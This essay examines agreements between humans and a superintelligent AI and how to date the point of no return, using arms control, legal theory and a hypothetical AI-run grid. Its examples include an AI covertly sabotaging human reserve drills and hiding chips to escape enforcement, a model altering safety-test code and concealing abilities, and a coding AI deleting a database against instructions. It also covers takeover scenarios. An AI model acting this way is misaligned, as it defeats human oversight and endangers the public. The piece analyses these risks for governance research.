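# Points of no return in agreements between humans and superintelligent AI

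## Agreements with a superintelligence and the problem of a breach that cannot be answered

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and persuasion. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, lawyers, economists and AI safety researchers have started to ask what an agreement between humans and a superintelligence could contain and whether it would hold. Much of the doubt concerns the AI, which would plan better than the people it deals with and might break the terms. Humans could remedy some breaches, but others might leave them with no way to do so. The *point of no return* is the last moment at which humans can still act to bring the agreement back into force. Because there is no real agreement to study, the evidence on where that moment lies comes from arms control, formal models, comparable cases among humans and tests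 of present AI systems.

In the agreements discussed here, the AI is itself a party. This distinguishes them from treaties about AI, whose parties are states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, offers draft text for a treaty under which governments would stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Agreements with an AI also differ from alignment, the effort to give an AI goals that match human ones. They matter when those goals may differ, since perfect alignment would leave no conflict to bargain over, as Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*.

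### Who the parties are and what they might promise

The human party could be a company, a government or a group of states. A company can promise its own money and computers, but it has no authority to promise anything on behalf of a nation.

The party on the AI side is harder to identify, because one model can run as many thousands of copies at once. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a journalist's survey of the idea, raises the question of whether humans would be dealing with a single chat session or with the whole underlying model, and whether a promise from one session binds the rest. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) suggest that this difficulty may be smaller than it looks, because copies that share identical goals and can coordinate behave as one decision-maker. Mohseni likewise treats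 all the AI systems in use at a given time as one party for most purposes, and infers that party's preferences from what the systems reliably do. On this approach, humans can make an agreement with an AI without first settling whether it is conscious, as long as its behaviour responds to what the other side offers or threatens.

The proposed terms vary widely in scale. Among the smallest are ordinary bargains of the kind Salib and Goldstein favour, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, would make it a crime to delete an AI and would give the AI ownership of its weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) and of the computers it needs. Humans would continue to supply energy, chips and working infrastructure, and the AI would contribute to science and the economy. Rights would widen and constraints would loosen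 step by step as each side proved trustworthy. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) lists principles for both parties, including that humans respect the AI's privacy and that the AI show empathy and altruism and accept "constraint mechanisms". *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It by researchers at the institute MIRI, describes and rejects a much larger deal, in which humans let a young AI grow into a superintelligence and it spends a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful.

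These terms also differ in how easily anyone could tell that the AI had broken them. Inspectors can check a limit on the number of chips an AI may use by counting the chips, but they have no way to measure empathy, and nobody could check a promise about the far future for a very long time.

### Deals with weaker AIs

Most current discussion concerns an easier case, in which humans are still the stronger party. Suppose a company suspects that one of its models is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model could cause trouble but has only a slim chance of seizing power, and the company will probably replace it with a better model soon. A modest but reliable payment might then serve the model's goals better than an attempt to seize power.

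Humans would most like to buy information. Transformer reports that, for the right price, a model might admit that it had spent weeks altering the code behind a set of safety tests to make itself look less dangerous. Humans might also buy honest effort from a model that had been hiding its abilities, or a promise not to attempt a takeover, though that promise seems impossible to verify. They could pay in money or computing time. In one version, the developer pays into a foundation whose trustees act for the AI. The trustees release part of the money as checks succeed and hold most of it until there are better tools for establishing whether the AI kept its side of the agreement.

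A large obstacle to such deals is that the AI may not believe the humans. Developers routinely place models in invented situations to see how they behave, so a model has good reason to suspect that any offer is another test. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that AI companies adopt honesty policies. Under these policies, a company would mark genuine offers with a marker it never uses falsely, and would compensate any model it had deceived for a safety test.

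There is a little experimental evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus, a model several generations old, the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objection straight to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models. The experiment suggests that an offer can change a present model's behaviour, but it has little bearing on whether a much stronger AI would keep a promise it could gain by breaking.

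Salib and Goldstein sort AIs by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, whatever its goals. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping human control, but all-out conflict would be risky for it. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Salib and Goldstein aim their proposals at the middle group, but they warn against assuming that every superintelligence belongs in the top one, since human labour might stay worth buying long after AIs had surpassed humans at every task. Superintelligence describes ability, so it does not settle how much power humans have left, though it does make the AI likely to be the stronger party. The main worry is then whether the AI will keep performing its side of the agreement, rather than whether humans will pay, as in the early deals.

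If Anyone Builds It argues that humans could not strike a deal early, while they are strong, and rely on it later. The reasons it gives are that humans cannot tell which commitments will survive the AI's growth, and that the grown AI may not regard itself as the party that made the promise, much as most adults feel no duty to keep promises they made at age four. A companion page, *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, argues that leverage over a weak AI does not limit the options it will have as a superintelligence. This argument is based on first principles rather than any test, and it depends on the claim that humans will not learn to read an AI's future decisions from its present workings. The same essay allows that binding deals would become possible in theory if humans did learn to do this.

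### What enforcement takes for granted

A *breach* is an act or omission by the AI that violates the agreed terms. An AI that steals computers commits a breach, and so does one that lets a required drill lapse. *Verification* is how humans find out whether the AI is keeping the terms, using means such as inspections, meters and records. A *response* is what humans do about a breach to stop it, undo it or leave the AI no better off for it.

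*Leverage* is what humans can withhold from the AI or inflict on it, which gives it a reason to keep terms it would rather drop. Mohseni distinguishes the AI's dependence on things humans supply, such as labour and chips, from humans' ability to harm it if cooperation fails. He measures that harm as a fraction of what the AI could produce, so leverage can shrink as the AI grows, even if humans remain just as strong. Harm that would halve a small AI's output may barely reduce a large one's.

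Contract law shows how leverage can work well. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a buyer and a seller who each have 1 unit of benefit if they don't trade and 3 if the seller delivers and the buyer pays. If the seller delivers but the buyer refuses to pay, the buyer has 5 and the seller 0, and the reverse is true if the seller cheats. Each side therefore does better by cheating whatever the other does, and because both can see this, no trade takes place. If a court would make the cheat pay damages that leave each side with 2, cheating an honest partner becomes worse than performing, which brings 3. The trade then goes ahead, usually without anyone needing to sue.

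Courts influence how parties behave before a breach only because everyone expects that, after one, the injured party will still be able to bring a claim, and a court will still exist and be able to seize the assets of whoever broke the contract. In ordinary commerce these assumptions are so safe that people rarely state them.

Salib and Goldstein describe a contract that courts could not enforce. An AI and a company promise not to harm each other, and the AI breaks the promise by permanently disempowering or destroying humanity. No functioning court would remain, and perhaps no human to bring the claim, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the AI no reason to keep this promise, however fair the courts were when the contract was signed. The argument also applies to smaller catastrophes, because a court that can still rule cannot help the injured party if nobody can carry out its orders.

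States have long made agreements without any court above them, leaving the injured party to enforce the terms. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) sets out what this requires in a power-sharing deal between rivals such as the United States and China: each side must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities, both must care enough about future cooperation, and no single defection may be decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles so that each side stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. Arms-control practice also judges verification partly by whether it leaves time to respond. But these lessons come from powers of roughly comparable strength, and they don't settle whether an agreement with a superintelligence could meet the same conditions. The condition most in doubt is that no single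 defection be decisive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that peace is stable when an attacker expects its own demise, and that strong imbalances of power between human groups have generally gone badly for the weaker one.

A party that nobody can punish may still keep its word. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the treaties that European colonists broke once Native American tribes could no longer resist, but concedes in a footnote that some European factions mostly kept theirs. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes one possible reason for such restraint. An AI too powerful for humans to sanction might still limit what it takes from them if they could move to a rival AI. Humans would then be relying on the AI's incentives rather than on their own ability to respond to a breach.

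### An example: the grid, the ports and the chip plants

Suppose a superintelligence runs the electricity grid, ports and computer chip plants of a country of 40 million people, and has agreed to three terms. The population and every figure in the table are assumptions, and none comes from a real country or proposal.

| Term | Assumed figure | What a breach could look like |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on the computing the AI commands | 1 million AI chips | The AI runs extra chips that it has left out of the records |
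| No copies of the AI outside registered sites | 20 data centres | A copy sits on a computer anywhere else, running or merely stored |
| A human reserve practises running the grid by hand | 3,000 people, for 48 hours every three months | The AI cancels a drill, or secretly steadies the grid during one so that the drill tests nothing |

In return, the AI may use a tenth of the chips (assumed) for its own purposes, and the country will not delete it while it keeps the terms. Inspectors visit each data centre every 30 days (assumed). If they find a breach, the country's main response is to cut the electricity to one or more sites. But the AI runs the grid, so humans can do this against its wishes only if they can run the grid without it. The other two terms therefore depend on the drills, which look like the least important of the three. The chip plants are a further problem, because the AI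 makes the chips that the inspectors have to count.

If the AI puts 50,000 chips (assumed) into service above the cap, the inspectors notice on their next visit. The reserve takes over the grid, two data centres lose power, and the AI gives up the extra chips to get them back. If the same breach happens ten years later (assumed), after a long run of drills in which the AI was quietly doing the work, the inspectors notice just as quickly, but the reserve cannot keep the grid stable. Cutting off the AI would black out the hospitals and ports along with the data centres, for longer than the country could bear.

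The example assumes that on the day of signing, the 3,000 people in the reserve can run the grid. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the view that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment is irreversible, because humans could never regain control of it or change its goals. If that is right, the point of no return comes before anyone signs anything, and no choice of terms can move it. If the example's assumption holds instead, the remaining questions are what would make a breach of these terms irreversible and whether humans could know beforehand where that line lies.

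## What "irreversible" means and where the point of no return lies

In the grid example, humans can reverse a breach of the chip cap soon after signing but not ten years later. Whether a breach is irreversible therefore depends on both the breach and what humans can still do about it.

### Three senses of the word

People use *irreversible* in at least three senses. Some outcomes are impossible to undo, such as a death or the extinction of a species. Others would take too much time or too many resources to undo, such as the clearing of a forest that would need a century to regrow. Still others cause a loss that no payment or substitute would make up for.

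The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, warns that "impossible to undo" covers far too much if people take it literally. Time runs one way, so an afternoon spent playing tennis is as irrecoverable as an extinct species. He also doubts that there is a sharp line between the reversible and the irreversible, because people can often restore a damaged area at a cost that ranges from trivial to prohibitive. A permanent loss isn't necessarily important either. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but people don't take special precautions to prevent it.

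American courts deal with the third sense when someone requests a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an act while the case is still running. The requester must show that "irreparable harm" is likely. In 1987 the Supreme Court refused to presume such harm in every environmental case, though it accepted that money can seldom make up for environmental injury. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, if the available remedies are not enough, or perhaps if outsiders can never know whether they are enough. That last possibility matters for agreements with an AI. If an AI says it has deleted an unregistered copy of itself, humans may be unable to confirm that no others exist.

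An outcome can also become irreversible in practice even when people could still physically reverse it. US law requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they decide on it, while changing course is still easy. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, reasoned that an agency does harm simply by deciding without the study, because officials are much less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one that has barely begun.

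Economists put a value on that period. If a decision is irreversible and better information is on its way, it is worth paying something to keep the choice open, and they call that amount *option value*. In the grid example, the country buys an option by paying 3,000 people to practise a job that it hopes they will never have to do. Sunstein cautions that there may be irreversible losses on every side. If humans answered a breach by deleting every copy of the AI, they could not undo that either, which is one reason to prefer a power cut as the standard response.

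### A scale of time, cost and difficulty

The most developed work on irreversibility in agreements concerns nuclear disarmament. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have endorsed "irreversible" disarmament since 2000 without defining it. In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the Swiss government, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) argue that the dictionary meaning cannot apply, since any state with enough money and determination could build the weapons again. They borrow Sunstein's point about price and treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. Disarmament is more irreversible the more costly and difficult it would be for the state to rearm.

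A state at the low end has taken its warheads apart but kept its factories and the pits, the shaped plutonium or uranium cores of the weapons. It could rearm quickly, and Cliff and colleagues prefer to call it unarmed rather than disarmed. A state at the high end has also destroyed or exported all its weapons-usable material and closed the plants that could make more. North Korea was still near the low end when it disabled equipment at its Yongbyon site, because this would have delayed a restart by only about a year.

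How easily a state can rebuild a weapons programme depends mostly on the missing part that is hardest to replace. Cliff and colleagues point out that a state that lacks only an assembly plant can rearm easily, while a state that has the plant but cannot produce the nuclear material faces a huge industrial task. The same should be true of humans trying to recover from a breach. A country with spare generators, fuel and legal authority still cannot take back its grid if it has nobody who knows how to run one.

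Nick Ritchie has since widened the list of what a state would need to rebuild. Ritchie (2023), *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a weapons programme as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. Scholars of technology speak of "weak decline" when people stop using a technology but these elements survive, so the technology can be revived without much trouble. In "strong decline" the elements have decayed, for instance because the people with practical know-how have retired or died, and revival becomes very hard. Ritchie also distinguishes *adequate* irreversibility, which a state can reach by degrees, from *total* irreversibility, which it can only approach. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, a study from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, applies the idea of degrees to nine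 steps towards disarmament and estimates how hard each would be to reverse and to verify.

Christopher Ford, a former US State Department official, thinks it is a mistake to call nuclear disarmament "irreversible". In Ford (2024), *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament*, he argues that disarmament is never strictly irreversible, because engineers can rebuild what they once built from scratch, and more easily the second time. It is reasonable to ask how long rearmament would take and what it would cost, but those are matters of degree, and "irreversible" suggests an absolute. He also argues that the ability to rearm can be valuable. After the Cold War the United States kept some retired warheads in storage as insurance, and Ford believes that without them it would have cut its deployed weapons more slowly.

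Ford is right about the word, but his criticism doesn't undermine the scale, which consists of exactly the questions of degree that he accepts. His second complaint applies even more strongly to agreements with an AI. Irreversibility is desirable in disarmament because it makes returning to weapons hard, but it is undesirable in an agreement with a superintelligence because the human party wants compliance to be easy to restore.

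The difficulty of rebuilding a bomb factory depends mostly on physics and industry, but an AI may actively work to make an agreement harder to restore. A measure of the time, cost and difficulty of restoring an agreement is therefore incomplete unless it accounts for what the AI does in the meantime.

*The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a study of six arms control arrangements by Cliff and colleagues, distinguishes verification from irreversibility because inspectors can detect rearmament, and may deter it, but cannot stop it. The study reports that an international partnership on disarmament verification has combined the two, defining adequate irreversibility as a state's inability to reverse its commitment without the observing country finding out. In year ten of the grid example, discovering the extra chips promptly would not change the outcome.

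### How bad and how lasting

Writers on AI risk disagree on whether *loss of control* has to be permanent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to last. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Read literally, only the European definition covers a recent incident in which a coding AI wiped a company's database against explicit instructions.

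Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reviewed 130 works to see what people describe when they write about loss of control. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, they report finding 40 scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They rated each of the 12 on two dimensions. *Severity* is how many people the event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm already under way.

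The resulting classification has three levels. A "deviation" does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold the researchers adapted from a US government risk assessment, and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but humans can contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible. Of the 12 concrete scenarios, 8 were bounded and 4 were strict, and all 4 strict scenarios were human extinction. In one bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the systems offline.

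Separating severity from persistence is an advance, but the measurements do not keep them separate. Stix and colleagues had no independent figures for persistence, so they used the same economic estimate for both, as they acknowledge in a footnote. A scenario's two scores are therefore always equal, and the chart cannot show a case in which one is high and the other low. They also left out the gradual disempowerment of humans because it is so uncertain. Persistence, as they use the term, concerns stopping a process, which they compare to catching a row of dominoes in mid-fall, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. An agreement needs somebody to reverse what the process has already done.

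### A breach that kills and a breach that hurts nobody

Two breaches in the country with the AI-run grid show that the severity of a breach doesn't determine how long it persists. In the heatwave breach, the AI runs extra chips above its cap and diverts electricity to them during the hottest week of the year, killing an assumed 200,000 people. The reserve is well practised, so it takes over the grid and cuts power to the data centres, and within days the AI is back under its cap. In the drill breach, the AI secretly steadies the grid during every practice session until the reserve can no longer run the grid. Nobody is hurt, and the electricity supply is as good as ever.

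The heatwave breach is irreversible by ordinary standards, because the deaths can't be undone or compensated. By the same standards, the drill breach hardly counts as a loss, since no one has suffered harm they would sue over. But after the heatwave, the terms are in force again, and the AI has learned that breaking them has consequences for it. After the drill breach, the cap on chips, the ban on unregistered copies, and any new term the country might add to prevent another heatwave last only as long as the AI chooses to respect them.

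In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes *domination*, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from *incapacitation*, in which people can no longer get food and shelter or build a good life, and *disenfranchisement*, in which humans lose their influence over the course of civilisation. On the account he adopts, one party can dominate another without ever using its power. So the country may be dominated after the drill breach even if its people live exactly as they did before.

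An agreement should therefore guard against the kind of irreversibility in the drill breach, which is the loss of the ability to restore the terms. Every protection against a deadly breach depends on that ability, except the AI's own goodwill.

The best objection is that this gets the priorities backwards. The heatwave killed 200,000 people, while the drill breach gave the AI a power it might never use. A country signs an agreement to protect its people, not to preserve the agreement, so it should not care more about its reserve than about its dead. Bales leaves open how bad unused domination is and focuses mostly on the active kind.

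The heatwave killed 1 in 200 of the country's 40 million people. Counting only lives, the drill breach is worse if it creates more than a 1 in 200 chance that the AI will later let everyone die, or an equivalent chance of some smaller disaster. Someone who trusts the AI's goodwill enough to put the risk lower than that should fear the heatwave more. But humans cannot confirm the AI's goals, so that much trust seems hard to justify, and the drill breach seems the greater danger. The objection does establish that an agreement also needs limits on harm, because a response that arrives in time to restore the terms may come far too late for the people in the heatwave.

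### The date when it is too late

If the ability to act is what counts, the important date is when that ability is lost. Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument about AI risk in general in an informal 2020 essay, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. People who planned their careers around the arrival of powerful AI tended to ask when an AI would control the world politically. Kokotajlo argued that they should ask when people trying to reduce the risk would lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which might be years earlier. He called that date the point of no return.

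He gave three hypothetical cases. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, and rivals will soon release their own before anyone can persuade them not to. Conquest might take years, but the outcome is already settled. In the second, weaker AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI-driven persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously, even though the AI is not very capable at anything else.

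The essay contains no data, but logic is enough to support its main point that planning has to aim at the last date on which action works. The details are less precise. The loss of influence is relative to a particular "we", here people working on AI risk, and different people have different options. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may be lost gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun, in which case there is no single day to find.

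An agreement makes it easier to define "we" and the influence in question. "We" means the human party, and the influence is its ability to bring specified terms back into force.

### An exact definition

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed with several colleagues, provides tools for defining a point of no return precisely. It deals with systems that someone steers and that must stay within certain limits, such as a fishery that has to feed a town without running out of fish. Its central task is to find the starting positions from which the system can still stay within those limits. Applying it to an agreement requires a description of the situation and three choices.

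The *state* is everything that bears on the dispute at a given moment: who can operate the switches, how many trained people there are, how much fuel the hospitals have. K is the set of states in which the AI is keeping the terms. C is the set of states that humans can bear, which excludes a month without electricity. T is the time allowed for restoring the agreement, counted from the start of the breach.

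A state is *recoverable* if humans have a strategy that, whatever the AI does, takes them into K before T runs out without leaving C on the way. A strategy is a rule for choosing what to do next based on what humans have seen so far. The point of no return is the moment when the state stops being recoverable. If no breach has happened yet, we test whether the state is recoverable by supposing that the AI breaks the terms now. The point of no return can therefore come before any breach, for instance if the members of the reserve retire and the government does not replace them.

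Humans need a single strategy that works against everything the AI could do. It isn't enough for each possible AI action to have some reply that would have worked, because humans might discover the right reply only afterwards.

In principle, one can find the recoverable states by working backwards from the deadline. With no time left, the recoverable states are the bearable ones in which the AI is already keeping the terms. With one day left, add every bearable state from which humans have a move that leads into that set, however the AI replies. With two days left, add the states from which some move leads into the one-day set, and so on. If R(n) is the set with n days left, and f(x, u, a) is the state that follows state x when humans do u and the AI does a, then:

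- R(0) contains the states that are in both K and C.
- R(n + 1) contains R(0), together with every state x in C for which there is a human move u such that f(x, u, a) is in R(n) for every AI move a.

In the grid example, suppose that emergency fuel keeps the hospitals and water pumps going for 6 days. Suppose also that the reserve needs 3 days to get the grid running by hand after a genuine drill, that each drill the AI spoils adds half a day, and that the reserve has no other way to train. Finally, suppose that cutting power to the data centres forces the AI to comply. After six spoiled drills the reserve needs exactly 6 days, so the country can still win a confrontation. After the seventh it needs 6.5 days, which is longer than the fuel lasts, and the situation is no longer recoverable.

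Under this definition, humans in a recoverable state after a breach always have at least one move that keeps recovery within their power, whatever the AI does. They leave the set of recoverable states only by making some other move, such as waiting, often because they don't know that they need to act. After that, the AI can respond to every human move in a way that keeps them outside the set until the deadline. Despite the phrase "no return", the terms might still come back into force, but only if the AI allows it or makes a mistake.

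The three choices also connect the definition to the ordinary senses of "irreversible". With unlimited time and no limit on what humans can bear, the recoverable set leaves out only breaches that are impossible to undo. A shorter T or a stricter C also leaves out breaches that would take too long to undo or demand too much of humans. Harm that is impossible to compensate doesn't count unless someone adds it to the definition. Anyone persuaded by the objection about the heatwave could write a ceiling on deaths into C, but one date would then be used to answer two different questions. Because an AI could comply briefly and then resume the breach, a sensible version of K requires the terms to stay in force for a set period.

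Real responses are never certain to work, so a practical definition has to allow for chance. A state is recoverable if humans can secure at least a probability p of restoring the terms, whatever the AI does. Suppose the reserve has a 98% chance of success after a genuine drill, and each spoiled drill reduces that chance by a tenth of its current value. The chance is about 88% after one spoiled drill, 52% after six and 47% after seven. A country that insists on 90% passes its point of no return at the first spoiled drill, while a country that accepts 50% passes it at the seventh, a year and a half later. The AI does the same thing in both countries, so the date depends partly on how much risk humans accept, which the parties have to choose.

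### Breach, no return, discovery and harm

If the point of no return is defined exactly, it can be dated alongside the events that people would notice. The table does this for the drill breach, using the simpler version of the definition. All the dates are assumed.

| Time since signing | What happens | What humans know |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | **Breach:** the AI spoils a drill for the first time | The drill went well |
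| 3 years 6 months | **No return:** the AI spoils its seventh drill | The drill went well |
| 10 years | The AI runs 50,000 chips above its cap | Nothing until the next inspection |
| 10 years 1 month | **Discovery:** inspectors find the chips, and the reserve tries to take over the grid and fails | The AI has broken the terms and the reserve cannot respond |
| 12 years | **Visible harm:** the AI diverts power from hospitals and people die | Everything |

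Any response has to come within the eighteen months between the breach and the point of no return. A country that waited for visible harm would act eight and a half years too late. The monthly inspections don't help, because the inspectors count chips and the dangerous breach happened somewhere else.

The order and timing of these events differ in other breaches. When an AI exceeds its cap soon after signing, discovery follows within a month and the point of no return never arrives. In a sudden attack, all four events could happen within an hour. And if the government lets the reserve deteriorate without the AI's help, the point of no return comes before the breach, so inspectors who look only for violations will find none until it is too late. Stix and colleagues have this in mind when they call loss of control a "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say when control was lost.

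### What the point of no return is not

Three better-known ideas are easy to confuse with this one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. An AI with that advantage could defeat any attempt to enforce an agreement, so the point of no return would already have passed. But an AI can also pass that point without the advantage. An AI that has quietly spoiled seven drills may be unable to conquer anything, but it has freed itself from one agreement by making itself too disruptive to switch off in one country.

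*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls an AI *prepotent* if deploying it would change the human habitat at least as much as humanity has changed it, in a way that humans could not stop. Prepotence and the point of no return both concern what humans can no longer prevent. But prepotence is a property of a technology and requires an enormous effect on the world, while the point of no return depends on the situation in which the AI is used. The same AI can take a country without a well-trained reserve past that point, but not a country that has one.

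In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so the term depends on how much value the future can still hold. Humans who can't enforce an agreement have lost a safeguard, but whether they also lose their potential depends on what the AI does next. They may still flourish if it is benevolent or simply indifferent to the things they want. In a remark that Kokotajlo quotes, Ord advises people to focus on the time when they can still do something about a catastrophe, rather than the time when it happens.

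### Whether a change of political will can reopen the way back

A sceptic could reply that no such point is final, because the greatest obstacle to action is usually political and politics changes. A parliament that refuses to cut off the AI this year may vote to do so after an election. If the will to act can return at any time, "no return" seems to have no clear meaning.

Under the definition, humans have not passed the point of no return while they still have a strategy that works, even if they refuse to use it. A country that could switch off the data centres has therefore not passed its point of no return, however firmly it refuses to do so. Once that point has passed, a change of heart does not help. The literature on disarmament makes the same distinction between ability and willingness, which Ritchie calls capacity and intent. Cliff and colleagues imagine a state that gives up its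 weapons and then, a year later under new leaders, decides to rearm. How far the new leaders can act on that decision depends on whether their predecessors had already destroyed the nuclear material and closed the plants.

Past arms control agreements give the sceptic only limited support, because the large powers involved kept the factories and expertise they would need to change course. *The Irreversibility Paradox* concludes that irreversibility in arms control is above all political. Almost every agreement lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Ford likewise observes that nuclear disarmament has lasted where politics changed first, as when Argentina and Brazil replaced their military governments. Politics decided the outcome in these cases because the capacity to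 change course was never in doubt, whereas that capacity is the main uncertainty in an agreement with a superintelligence.

A harder version of the objection is that "humans" are not a single agent. Cutting off the AI might take a vote, an order and several thousand people willing to carry it out. If an AI's persuasion has left the parliament permanently unable to agree, nobody can get the AI switched off, even though the switch still works. Two of Kokotajlo's three cases are of this kind. The definition therefore has to specify what counts as a human move. It could include anything that people could physically do, or only what existing institutions could decide and carry out in the time available, which gives an earlier date. The earlier date is safer to plan around but harder to establish, since historians cannot agree on when even past governments lost the ability to act.

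The sceptic's point about fluctuating will does matter in practice before the point of no return, because a government that delays can pass that point. Suppose an engineer had discovered the spoiled drills in the third year, after five of them had taken place, when the reserve could still restore the grid in 5.5 days. If the government had put off the confrontation for eight months, until after an election, it would have had a mandate to act, but by then the reserve would have needed longer to restore the grid than the hospitals' fuel would last.

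## Detecting a violation in time to respond

From the early 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, American officials had to decide how much monitoring was enough, because they could not watch everything the other side did. They settled on the rule that monitors should discover any violation that matters while there is still time to respond. An agreement with a superintelligence could use the same rule, but only if somebody can say which violations matter and when it will be too late to respond. A government that knows how long it has to respond is also less likely to put off the confrontation until after an election.

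### From "adequate" to "effective"

President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the American delegation at SALT, the talks that produced the first limits on strategic arms. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met this standard if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, early enough for the United States to respond effectively. The physicist Allan Krass traces the idea in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his 1985 book on verification for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. When Congress put the requirement into law in 1977, the House suggested the word "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it seemed less ambiguous.

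Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, argued that the Soviet Union was in a "double bind". If it cheated little enough to escape notice, it would gain too little to justify the political risk. If it cheated enough to change the military balance, the United States would find out in time to respond. His argument depended on both sides already having huge arsenals, so that a small secret addition would change very little.

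Brown belonged to what Krass calls the "substantive" school. Its "legalistic" critics thought every violation important, because a state that tolerates small ones loses the credibility to object to large ones. Members of a third, "metaphysical" school presumed that the Soviets were cheating. They had a saying they called a theorem: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The saying is true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and suggested that Mrs Brown would be suspicious if her husband said he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. Krass adds that in arms control, the alternative to agreeing on what is adequate is to have no arms control.

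The Reagan administration changed the standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective". Eugene Rostow, the first head of its arms control agency, wanted verification that would detect real threats in time and leave fewer ambiguous situations to argue about. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) calls the new test more stringent and associates it with on-site inspections. Krass thought the change of word was mostly symbolic.

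A speech by Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, gives some support to both views. Nitze spoke in December 1987, a week after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned their intermediate-range missiles. The text is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He said effective verification meant making sure the other side had not exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way and, if it had, being able "to detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". Earlier administrations had meant almost exactly this by "adequate". But the methods were stricter, because American inspectors could now count the Soviet missiles, watch their destruction and return to the former bases at short notice.

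Nitze conceded that the Soviets might still hide a missile. Only a right to inspect any place at any time would give much hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want to grant Soviet inspectors the same right on its own territory. He thought a few hidden missiles would not matter much, because the Soviets could not make them a useful force without testing them, training troops to use them and maintaining bases for them, all of which the Americans would notice.

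### Why disputes about verification are often about something else

In the conclusion of the SIPRI book, Krass argues that almost 40 years of experience support only one workable standard, the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond appropriately. If monitors have to treat every violation as equally important, they must look harder at everything, which produces more false alarms. The resulting accusations damage the political relationship the treaty depends on.

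Krass also argues that people who disagree about verification often really disagree about military doctrine. In one of his examples, proponents of ending the production of material for nuclear weapons considered monitoring adequate if it could detect secret production that exceeded a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. Production just below that limit, about 1% of the stockpile a year, would have been enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons are only good for deterring a nuclear attack can tolerate that, since neither side could escape retaliation, but someone who thinks even a small advantage brings political influence cannot. Better satellites would not settle their dispute, because they already agree about what the monitors would miss.

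Under an agreement with a superintelligence, people may agree that there are 50,000 extra chips but disagree about whether they are a serious breach, because they disagree about what an AI could do with them. An irreversibility threshold, an observable state of the world that marks the point of no return, would at least let them argue about a definite question, which is whether the breach would take humans past the threshold if nobody responded. If it would, the breach is significant, and the deadline for responding is set by how long the breach would take to bring humans to the threshold.

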